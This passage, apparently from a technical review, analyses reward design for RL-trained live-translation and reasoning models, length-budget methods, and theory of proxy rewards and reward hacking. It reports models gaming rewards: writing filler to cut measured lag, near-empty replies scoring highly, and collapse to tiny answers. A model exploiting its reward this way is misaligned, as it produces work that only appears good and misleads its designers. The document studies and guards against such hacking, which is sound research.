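| Ouyang and colleagues | 0.5 on latency | MetricX, normalised in groups of 16 | LAAL in seconds, set to 10 for failed sentences, then normalised |
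| Zheng | 0.01 on latency | 1 − WER, not normalised | Average word delay, scaled so that the fastest rollout gets 0 and the slowest 1 |

The first two rewards differ even though a weight of 2 on quality gives the same ratio as a weight of 0.5 on latency, because a standard deviation of latency means something different in each. In the second reward, it mostly reflects how many sentences failed the quality gate, so part of the weight on latency acts as a weight on quality.

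The absolute size of the reward also matters, because both teams' printed objectives use the weighted sum without dividing it by its standard deviation. The reward 2q − l is twice q − 0.5l, so the same KL coefficient constrains the model half as strongly under the first formula.

Zheng's weight of 0.01 can have as much effect as a weight of 0.5 on normalised scores, because it multiplies a delay score that always spans the full range from 0 to 1, while error rates within a group may differ by only a percentage point or two. If the delay scores have a standard deviation of about a third, the two weights are equivalent when the error rates have a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. When that spread is 5 points, the equivalent weight is only 0.07. Readers could compare weights across papers if each paper reported how much its reward falls for each word or second of delay, along with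 the typical spreads.

Some methods are meant to remove the need to choose the weight by hand. In *When Rewards Disagree*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) use rewards for format, accuracy and length to train a model to reason about videos. Their method, Group-Relative Advantage Balancing (GRAB), uses the correlations between the rewards to compute new weights for each group. The weights add up to 1 and minimise the variance of the weighted sum of normalised scores. They report 13% to 39% fewer tokens than with hand-tuned fixed weights, and competitive accuracy.

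With only two scores, however, the method always returns equal weights. If the weights are a and 1 − a and the correlation is ρ, the variance is

1 − 2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ)

This is smallest at a = 0.5 for any correlation below 1. GRAB then applies these weights to the raw scores, so for COMET and AL it would reduce to their unweighted sum. Lag can easily outweigh quality in that sum.

### A latency budget with an adjusted weight

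A designer may know that subtitles should run no more than two seconds behind on average without knowing how many COMET points to give up for one word less delay. Training can then adjust the latency weight automatically to meet that limit. The weight rises while average latency is above the limit and falls while latency is below it, stopping at zero, where only quality counts. In optimisation theory, such a weight is called a Lagrange multiplier.

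Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, use this method to shorten the answers of reasoning models. The reward is

r = c − λ × max(ℓ/B − 1, 0)

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the length in tokens and B is the budget. After each training step, the weight changes according to

new λ = λ + η × (average ℓ/B − 1)

and stays between zero and a maximum. The step size η controls how fast it moves. The table follows an invented run with a budget of 2,000 tokens, η = 0.1 and λ starting at zero.

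| Step | Average length | Over or under budget | λ after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | +50% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2,800 | +40% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 2,400 | +20% | 0.11 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1,800 | −10% | 0.10 |
| 6 | 1,600 | −20% | 0.08 |

Real step sizes are much smaller. At η = 0.002, one of the values the team tested, λ rises by 0.001 per step when the model is 50% over budget, so it takes 100 steps to reach 0.1.

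The maximum weight keeps length from mattering more than correctness. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and answers cut off at 4,000, the rule gives a maximum of 1. At that weight, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens scores 0, the same as a wrong answer within the budget. At any lower weight, the correct answer scores higher.

The penalty is zero below the budget, much like a latency floor. The team also tried a version that kept rewarding brevity below the budget. With this version, a small mathematics model with a budget of 550 tokens fell from 40% to 8% accuracy during training, and its answers shrank to fewer than ten tokens before it recovered.

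### What adjusting the weight achieved

The next table compares adjusted and fixed weights for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy and length are averages over four mathematics tests. The runs with fixed weights used a budget of 1,000 tokens.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO, no length term | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Fixed λ = 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
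| Fixed λ = 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| Fixed λ = 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| Adjusted λ, budget 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |
| Adjusted λ, budget 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |

With a budget of 1,000, the adjusted weight was slightly more accurate than the smallest fixed weight and used half the tokens. It was 5.5 points more accurate than the largest fixed weight at a similar length. The designer still has to choose η, but it matters much less than λ. At a budget of 1,500, accuracy stayed between 47.6% and 48.3% and length between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens as η rose from 0.001 to 0.01.

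Liu, Zhao and colleagues report a 52% reduction in length for the budget of 2,000, but the budget caused only part of this reduction. Training cut off every answer at 4,000 tokens, and GRPO with this cut-off but no length term shortened answers by a third. Adding the budget made answers 29% shorter than with the cut-off alone. On a different model, with a budget of 1,500, length fell by 71% and accuracy by 2.1 points, so the abstract overstates the result when it says the method "preserves or improves" accuracy.

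*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed and adjusted weights directly, using nearly the same rule. Each cell gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems, with the average token count in brackets.

| Model and target length | Before training | Fixed λ | Adjusted λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 4,000 tokens | 33.1% (15,727) | 31.5% (6,635) | 33.9% (5,873) |
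| 4 billion parameters, 12,000 tokens | 75.5% (19,553) | 73.5% (15,953) | 74.6% (14,428) |
| 4 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 75.5% (19,553) | 69.9% (12,072) | 70.1% (12,042) |

Adjusting the weight helped in the first two rows and made almost no difference in the third, where both versions lost more than five points. Each row includes only one fixed weight, so a better fixed value might have matched the adjusted weight. On two tests of general knowledge and science, the larger model with the 12,000-token target scored slightly higher with the fixed weight (71.2%) than with the adjusted one (70.4%).

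### Limits of a budget

The adjustment reacts slowly. In the run with the 4,000-token target, λ peaked around step 150 and was close to zero by about step 450. By the end of training, answers averaged about 2,000 tokens, half the target, even though going below the target earned no extra reward. When answers average half the target length, the rule with η = 0.005 lowers λ by only 0.0025 per step, so λ takes 200 steps to fall from 0.5 to zero. During those steps, the model is still learning to avoid long answers.

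A small λ can also have a large effect. If every answer in a LACONIC group is wrong and some exceed the budget, GRPO's division cancels λ, so the length pressure is as strong at 0.001 as at 0.1 and disappears only at exactly zero. LEASH avoids this for wrong answers, perhaps by accident. It scores a wrong answer −1 and cuts off all rewards below −1 to keep extreme values from disrupting training. The cut-off therefore acts as a quality gate, because a wrong answer can't lose any more reward for being long.

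A budget met in training may not hold afterwards. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the LACONIC model averaged 1,556 on the MATH test but 3,976 on the harder AIME problems. An average also permits long waits. Nine answers of 1,000 tokens and one of 11,000 average exactly 2,000, but one user in ten waits eleven times as long as the others. For live subtitles, the designer could limit the share of late outputs instead:

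new λ = λ + η × (share of sentences more than 3 seconds late − 5%)

In live translation, a budget would also compensate for the drift in the exchange rate. If the spreads changed so that speed counted for less and the lag rose above the budget, λ would rise too. Ouyang and colleagues' model became slower than its supervised starting point at λ = 0.5. With a budget set at the starting lag, λ would have kept rising, which would probably have lowered quality. The latency measure must still be sound, because a model that lowers AL with filler would meet its budget without translating any sooner.

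Some methods reverse the roles of quality and latency. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) fixes a minimum level of performance and reduces the length budget while the model meets that minimum. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Su and Cardie adjust the penalty weight based on the model's accuracy. These methods suit a designer who can specify the lowest acceptable quality but has no target latency.

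### Plot the scores, then read the outputs

The combined reward is a poor guide to whether training is working, whatever the weight. If the designer normalises both scores within each group, the average reward is zero at every step, even if the translations turn into nonsense. The first test is therefore to plot the raw quality and latency scores separately during training. Xu and colleagues used this test to see that COMET and AL fell together in the run without a floor.

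Plots can also show problems that the final scores don't. The LACONIC run that collapsed to fewer than ten tokens and then recovered produced a model that scored 37.2% with 576 tokens. The model trained with the proper penalty scored the same with 566 tokens, so a designer who looked only at the finished models would have considered the two rewards equally safe.

AL may fall because the model has become faster, but someone has to read the outputs to rule out other explanations, such as exploiting the reward. Reading a random sample is inefficient. If one output in a hundred exploits the reward, a reader of 50 random outputs has a 61% chance of seeing no exploits. A better place to start is the fastest outputs and those with the highest rewards, because an exploit worth learning should be among them.

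The raw scores are more useful than the normalised reward for sorting, because even the best of five bad translations gets a high normalised reward. The reply "Yes, I understand. Thank you." would have appeared near the top of a list sorted by MetricX, and probably of one sorted by speed. The reader also needs the source text to notice when a fluent translation omits something.

### Compare curves at equal delay

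Once the outputs look sound, the next test is whether the trained model offers a better trade-off than the old one. Comparing the two at only one setting can make the improvement look larger or smaller than it is. Xu and colleagues' headline result overstated the gain in speed by comparing a low-latency setting with a high-latency one. In Zheng's results, the word error rate alone understates the improvement at the 480-millisecond setting. Training seems to have lowered it by only 0.4 points, but the trained model was also faster.

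Zheng measured both models at four settings, so their error rates can be compared at equal delay. A straight line between the supervised model's results at 0.91 and 1.15 seconds gives an estimated error rate of 8.65% at 1.04 seconds, the trained model's delay. The trained model's error rate is 7.84%, so the gain at equal delay is about 0.8 points, twice as large as it first appeared. On the same curve, the supervised model needs about 1.54 seconds to reach 7.84%, so training saved about half a second at equal accuracy.

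Two more results are worth adding to the chart. The first is from a model trained with the latency weight set to zero, which shows how much of the improvement comes from the quality reward alone. The second is from the trained model when it is given the whole input before it starts. The model has less context when translating live, so it shouldn't do better live than with the whole input. Xu and colleagues' model passes this check, since its COMET scores are slightly higher with whole sentences than live.

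Ouyang and colleagues found that their live model sometimes outscored a model that translated with the full context. They lacked the computing power to train the full-context model with reinforcement learning as well. The result could therefore mean that reinforcement learning improved translation in general, or that it taught the live model to score higher on the metrics without translating better.

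### Scores that training didn't use

A better quality-latency curve is weak evidence of improvement if quality is measured with the same metric used as the reward. Ouyang and colleagues trained with MetricX and also used it to choose the final checkpoint, so any exploit of MetricX that raised a checkpoint's score also made that checkpoint more likely to be chosen.

At a lag of about 1.5 seconds, COMET rose after training by up to 7 points, MetricX by up to 1.25 and BLEURT by up to 4, across translation into Chinese, German and Japanese. But in the English–Chinese comparison of four reward designs, BLEU fell for all four, though it ranked them in the same order as MetricX did. The BLEU scores therefore support the team's choice among the trained models, but not the claim that training improved on the supervised model.

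Gemini's grades supported the team's worry about reward hacking. They are useful evidence because Gemini is less closely related to MetricX than COMET and BLEURT are. The team read 100 outputs and found far more improvements than omissions. Some of the gain is therefore real, but the 7 COMET points are probably a poor measure of how large it is.

The evidence for SeqPO-SiMT is more consistent. Training used COMET, and at low latency BLEURT rose by 1.7 to 2.8 points on the three Chinese–English tests. BLEURT is a learned metric like COMET, so GPT-4's higher grades for the same translations are stronger evidence.

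### Ask people

Human judgment is the slowest test, so it makes sense to leave it until faster tests have eliminated the models that fail. In Xu and colleagues' study, professional interpreters preferred the trained model to the supervised one. They are well suited to this task because they know which losses are acceptable under time pressure and which mislead the listener.

But the human judges rated only Chinese to English, where GPT-4's grades had already risen clearly. Their judgments would have added more for English to Chinese, where the rise was small enough to be noise. They also judged only 100 sentences, which is enough to detect only a fairly large difference. Without ties, one model must win at least 61 of them for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

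Ouyang and colleagues used their human annotators, recruited from a university lab, only to choose the quality scorer. MetricX did better than three other scorers, but that doesn't establish that it would stay reliable when a model is trained to maximize its score. The only human evaluation of the finished system is the team's own comparison of 100 outputs.

People can judge quality by reading finished translations, but to judge whether better quality justifies a longer delay, they have to experience the delay, for example by watching a talk with subtitles that appear at the times the model produced them. Suppose viewers see two versions of the same talk, one of them two words slower and half a COMET point better. With λ = 2 on quality and the spreads from the first example, both versions get the same reward. If most viewers prefer the slower version, the designer should raise the weight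 on quality.

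## What the quality–latency reward shows about proxy rewards

The designer of a live translator wants listeners to understand the speaker in time to laugh at a joke or answer a question. No program can measure that during training, so the reward combines a translation metric with a measure of delay. This makes it a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of what the designer wants. Optimising a proxy can produce a model the designer doesn't want, even when the algorithm works perfectly.

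### Three faults that need different repairs

One fault is a measurement that an output can score well on without doing the job. For example, filler tokens lower AL but give the listener no information. Reducing the weight on latency doesn't fix this, because filler is still an easy way to earn the remaining latency reward. The designer has to change the measurement or limit it, for example with a floor.

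A wrong latency weight does harm even if quality and latency are both measured perfectly. Suppose a team chooses the weight for conference subtitles, and a hospital then uses the same reward to train a model that interprets for doctors. A patient would wait two more seconds to hear the right dose, but training would give up some of that accuracy for speed. Plots of quality and latency wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the change would look like an ordinary move along the Pareto front.

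The reward can also leave out something that listeners value, such as steady pacing. Ouyang and colleagues average the lag over the sentences of a recording, so five good translations that each arrive two seconds late get the same latency score as four that arrive after half a second and a fifth that takes eight. A listener to the second version would probably lose track at the fifth sentence. Both versions score the same whatever the latency weight, so the designer needs a new term or a limit on the longest delay.

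A fault in one part of the reward can look like a fault in another. When the trained model dropped the clause "as they are grayed out", the cause could have been too much weight on latency or a quality scorer that gives too little credit for completeness. Suppose the full translation scores −3.0 on MetricX with a lag of 1.6 seconds, and the shortened one scores −2.9 with a lag of 1.4 seconds. The shortened version scores better on both measures, so changing the weight on latency would not rank the full one first. In that case the fault is in the scorer, and only a better scorer or an extra check would help.

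### When a proxy and the true reward can disagree

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when improving a proxy reward could lower the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy has a higher average proxy reward than another but a lower average true reward. Any such pair of policies counts, even if training would never move from one to the other, because the path of training is hard to predict.

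Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is safe. Ignoring the kitchen never reverses a ranking, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic isn't safe, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

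Even the safe proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing averages 0.5 on both rewards. One that always cleans the kitchen averages 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these robots in opposite orders.

Language models also sample their output at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include every small variation on some policy, a proxy is safe only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The proof uses the fact that a policy's average under either reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. In any other case, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other.

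A wrong exchange rate is enough to cause such a conflict. Suppose listeners would accept one more word of lag for 0.3 points of quality, but the proxy requires 0.5. A change that adds 0.4 points and one word of lag then raises the true reward by 0.1 and lowers the proxy by 0.1. If the proxy required 0.31 points instead, the definition would still classify the pair as hackable, even though a wrongly rejected change would have raised the true reward by less than 0.01 per added word of lag.

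Skalse and colleagues call their definition "strict, arguably too strict". It also counts policies that do well on the true reward but badly on the proxy, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. They suggest ignoring disagreements that reduce the true reward by less than a set amount.

If there are finitely many policies, a safe proxy that doesn't simply copy the true ranking always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, which is that the policies must not all lie on one line, as they would if they differed only in how often they chose between the same two behaviours. The theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, so a designer who wants to use MetricX and LAAL can't rely on it to show that a proxy built from them is safe.

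The theory covers environments with finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Live translation meets these assumptions if the state includes all the text so far and the output has a maximum length. Group normalisation doesn't meet them, because it makes a rollout's reward depend on the rest of its group, so the theorem applies only to the raw weighted sum.

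The assumption about small variations is more doubtful. A model with seven billion parameters can't adjust the probability of every token in every context independently, so the policies it can represent don't fill any region of the full policy space. For infinite sets of this kind, Skalse and colleagues give one example where a safe proxy exists and one where none does. The general theorem doesn't prove, then, that every translation reward is hackable. But two models that differ by 0.4 points and one word of lag are enough to make the reward in the earlier example hackable, regardless of which other models exist.

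*Imperfect World Models* applies the same kind of definition to training simulators. A simulator is exploitable if it reverses the ranking that two policies would have in reality. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies. Ouyang and colleagues' training could cause one because it ignores computation time. For example, a version of their model that reasons before translating might write 70 tokens per chunk at 50 tokens per second. It would need 1.4 seconds for each 1.12-second chunk, so after 60 chunks it would be almost 17 seconds behind. In training, its latency would look the same as that of a model that kept up, so slightly better translations would earn it a higher reward.

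### What a short run and a KL penalty change

Skalse and colleagues show that it doesn't help to consider only policies that come close to the maximum proxy reward, because these still include every small variation on some policy. The same argument applies to policies close to a reference model. A limit on the KL divergence therefore can't make a hackable reward safe by their definition, but it can limit the damage. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, gives

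largest change in average true reward = range of the true reward × √(KL / 2)

where KL is the divergence between the two models over a whole output. At a divergence of 0.02, the average true reward can fall by at most 10% of its range. At 1, the limit is 71%, which is hardly any protection. An average of 0.01 per token reaches 1 after only 100 tokens.

The training objectives penalize KL divergence from the reference model but don't cap it, and the penalty didn't stop Xu and colleagues' model from writing filler when they removed the floor. The penalty also doesn't specifically target the changes that matter to listeners. Suppose the reference model ends a sentence before its last clause 5% of the time, and the trained model always does. With Ouyang and colleagues' formula and coefficient, the penalty at that point is about 0.02, while rewards within a group often differ by about 1. The penalty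 for dropping the clause can be smaller than the penalty for harmlessly rewording the sentence.

A less strict definition takes the starting model as the standard. In *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024), a proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove a guarantee for its method of correcting rewards.

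Under this definition, the test for live translation is whether the policy that scores best on the reward would serve listeners worse than the supervised model does. Researchers can check the correlation before training by comparing the reward with human ratings of the supervised model's translations. A high correlation doesn't rule out high rewards for bad outputs that the supervised model rarely produces. For example, "Yes, I understand. Thank you." would rarely have appeared among those translations, so its near-perfect MetricX score would have had little effect on the correlation.

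By the same standard, Ouyang and colleagues' finished model looks like an improvement, because their manual comparison found far more improvements than omissions. But the definition concerns the policy that maximises the proxy, and a run of at most 700 steps may stop well short of that policy. More training with the same reward could still make the model worse.

### What happens to the things left out

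Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied proxies that omit some of what a person values. In their model, the person values several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. All the attributes draw on a shared budget, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. A robot keeps improving a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, until the proxy is as close to its maximum as the budget allows.

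Their example is a recommender system with four attributes, whose squares can sum to at most 100. The table uses the same formulas for live translation, with invented starting values. The true utility is the sum of all four attributes, none of which can fall below zero, and the proxy is the sum of only accuracy and promptness.

| Stage | Accuracy | Promptness | Completeness | Steady pacing | Proxy | True utility |
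|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. True utility also rises at first, so the proxy would look successful to someone who stopped at the second row, but true utility ends below its starting value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. They also give the two conditions under which true utility eventually falls below any chosen level. First, pushing the attributes far enough in any direction must make the result either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum. The first condition typically holds when each further gain in an attribute is worth less than the last or uses more of the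 budget.

Live translation meets some of these assumptions. The rewards leave out steady pacing, and dropping words makes it easier to keep up. But the supervised model hadn't used up the budget, since training improved wording and meaning in many sentences without any obvious loss. The possible loss of utility is also limited because a listener can ignore a useless translation, though a plausible wrong one may do more harm. Above all, the theorem assumes that optimisation runs to convergence. A short run with a KL penalty stops earlier, perhaps while true utility is still rising.

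The paper also shows when optimizing a proxy improves true utility at first. It defines an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase, divided by the budget that increase uses. If the proxy covers the most sensitive attributes and the robot doesn't waste any of the others, every gain in the proxy close to the starting point is also a gain in true utility. In the table, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.17 for accuracy and promptness and 0.08 for the two omitted attributes. In the second row, all four sensitivities are equal, so the guarantee ends at the point where true utility peaks.

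Without the assumption about waste, the guarantee fails completely. The robot could then destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose either holding the omitted attributes constant or changing the proxy as their relative importance changes. Ouyang and colleagues similarly replaced the alignment tool after finding the empty replies. The next round might add a check for omissions, because missing clauses matter more once the rest of the translation is good.

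### Reading the reward as evidence

A designer who notices a new exploit can rewrite the reward, but until then the model follows the old one literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a system should instead treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. That evidence is strong for situations the designer had in mind and weak elsewhere.

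In their example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She never mentions lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. A robot that follows the reward literally may later drive into lava. But the engineer could have written the same reward whether or not she minded lava, since the robot would behave the same way in her tests. The robot should therefore remain uncertain about whether she minds lava, and avoid it.

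The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they consider:

probability of writing a reward ∝ exp(k × average true reward of the behaviour it produces there)

A larger k represents a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the reward the designer wrote.

For live translation, the method would start from the outputs the designer had seen, which contained little or no filler. Either column in the invented example below could describe what the designer wants.

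| Output | True reward if AL is all that matters | True reward if filler is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary translation | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Filler | 3 | −1 |

The two possibilities agree on ordinary translations, so the written reward is not evidence for one over the other. If both were equally likely beforehand, they still are. Filler then has an expected true reward of 1, higher than that of an ordinary translation, so uncertainty alone doesn't prevent the exploit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning, which gives more weight to bad possibilities and so would choose the ordinary translation.

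They tested the idea in small grid worlds. In one case, some cells look like grass to one sensor and like the target to another. The literal robot goes to these cells, while the cautious one goes to a target that both sensors recognize. Disagreement between translation metrics could serve as a similar warning.

The full calculation takes far too much computation for a large language model, because it has to compare the written reward with others the designer might have written and find out what behaviour each would produce. At 20 hours per training run, 100 alternatives would take almost twelve weeks on Ouyang and colleagues' 24 processors. But their rule of giving unpaired sentences the worst possible scores is a simple version of the same caution.

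### Why imperfect rewards often work

Most of the published quality–latency rewards did what their designers hoped, at least for a while. Xu and colleagues' reward raised COMET scores on every test set and usually lowered lag, and one floor stopped the collapse into filler. Including latency in the reward also seems to have reduced quality only slightly. Xu and colleagues report that their live model translated about as well as a version that was trained on COMET alone and received whole sentences.

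They also compared the live model with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model of the same size, which translated whole sentences.

| Test set | COMET, live model | COMET, chat model | GPT-4, live model | GPT-4, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese, MuST-C | 87.55 | 86.49 | 92.70 | 91.97 |
| Chinese–English, RealSI | 84.23 | 82.14 | 85.59 | 85.79 |

On MuST-C, the live model scored higher than a model that had the full sentence, whether judged by COMET or GPT-4. On RealSI, it scored two points higher on COMET but slightly lower with GPT-4. Training on COMET may have inflated its COMET score on RealSI, but the live model still came close to the full-sentence model.

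This record is consistent with the theory. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking, and wrote in 2022 that some care had usually been enough to avoid it. They cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who built flawed proxies by hand in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Crude bounds can work because they remove the largest differences between the proxy and the true reward, such as AL's unlimited credit for filler.

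Early success is weak evidence that longer training will also succeed. Skalse and colleagues describe cases in which the proxy reward and the true reward rise together until the true reward suddenly collapses. Most of Lee and colleagues' length-reward runs followed a similar course.

### Whether more terms help

Adding an omitted attribute to the reward can prevent most of the loss in true utility, but not necessarily all of it. In the four-attribute example, adding completeness to the proxy changes the final state to 5.8 for each of the three rewarded attributes and 0 for steady pacing. True utility ends at 17.3 instead of 14.1, but this is still below the starting value of 18 because optimisation now reduces pacing as far as it can.

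The new term is also a proxy and can have any of the three faults. A completeness score that checks for a counterpart to every source clause might reward a translation that renders each clause as a few disjointed words. A second fluency metric would add little protection if it missed the same omissions as the first.

Many extra terms also reward a means to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for a means can cause severe misalignment. In its example, an agent can reach a goal worth M, but must then spend a very long time elsewhere before it can return. The proxy also adds a reward of M/20 for each step the agent stays in an intermediate state. If the agent could reach the goal only once every 100 steps, it would average M/100 per step, so it would get five times as much reward by staying in the intermediate state and never reaching the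 goal.

A translation ends when its source ends, which limits how long a model can collect such a reward. AL without a floor is closest to the example, because each extra filler word raises the reward even if the model doesn't finish the translation.

Wang's bonus for accurate predictions was an extra term of this kind, since good predictions should help an agent complete its household or shopping tasks. None of the variants Wang tried in the two environments measurably beat a comparable run without the bonus. Some collapsed into an exploit that the agent had no reason to learn under the original reward.

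Wang also moved the prediction task out of the reward and instead trained the model separately to imitate the text of the next observation. This did not harm the four-billion-parameter model on the household tasks, 68.6% of which it completed with one random seed. However, versions that imitated shuffled or random text averaged 78.8%, so the benefit seems to have come from the extra training step, which may have stabilised the model, rather than from learning to predict. Two of the three eight-billion-parameter runs that imitated the real observations at full weight still collapsed.

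Extra reward terms helped in other experiments. Song and colleagues' spoken assistant began to answer sooner only after they added a sixth term, for consistent reasoning. In Joarder and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a model rewarded for confidence alone stopped giving answers, while one also rewarded for agreement between its answers stayed much more accurate. Together with Wang's results, these suggest that an extra term helps when it lowers the reward for an exploit that the other terms don't penalise, and does harm when it offers an easier way to earn reward than doing the task.

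Wang also built a warning rule on the finding that an extra term is most dangerous when it keeps varying within groups. The rule detected all three collapses in the held-out test runs, 13 to 73 steps in advance, and gave at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. Three collapses are too few to establish how reliable the rule is, but the designer of a translation reward could record latency's share of the reward variation within each group with almost no extra work.
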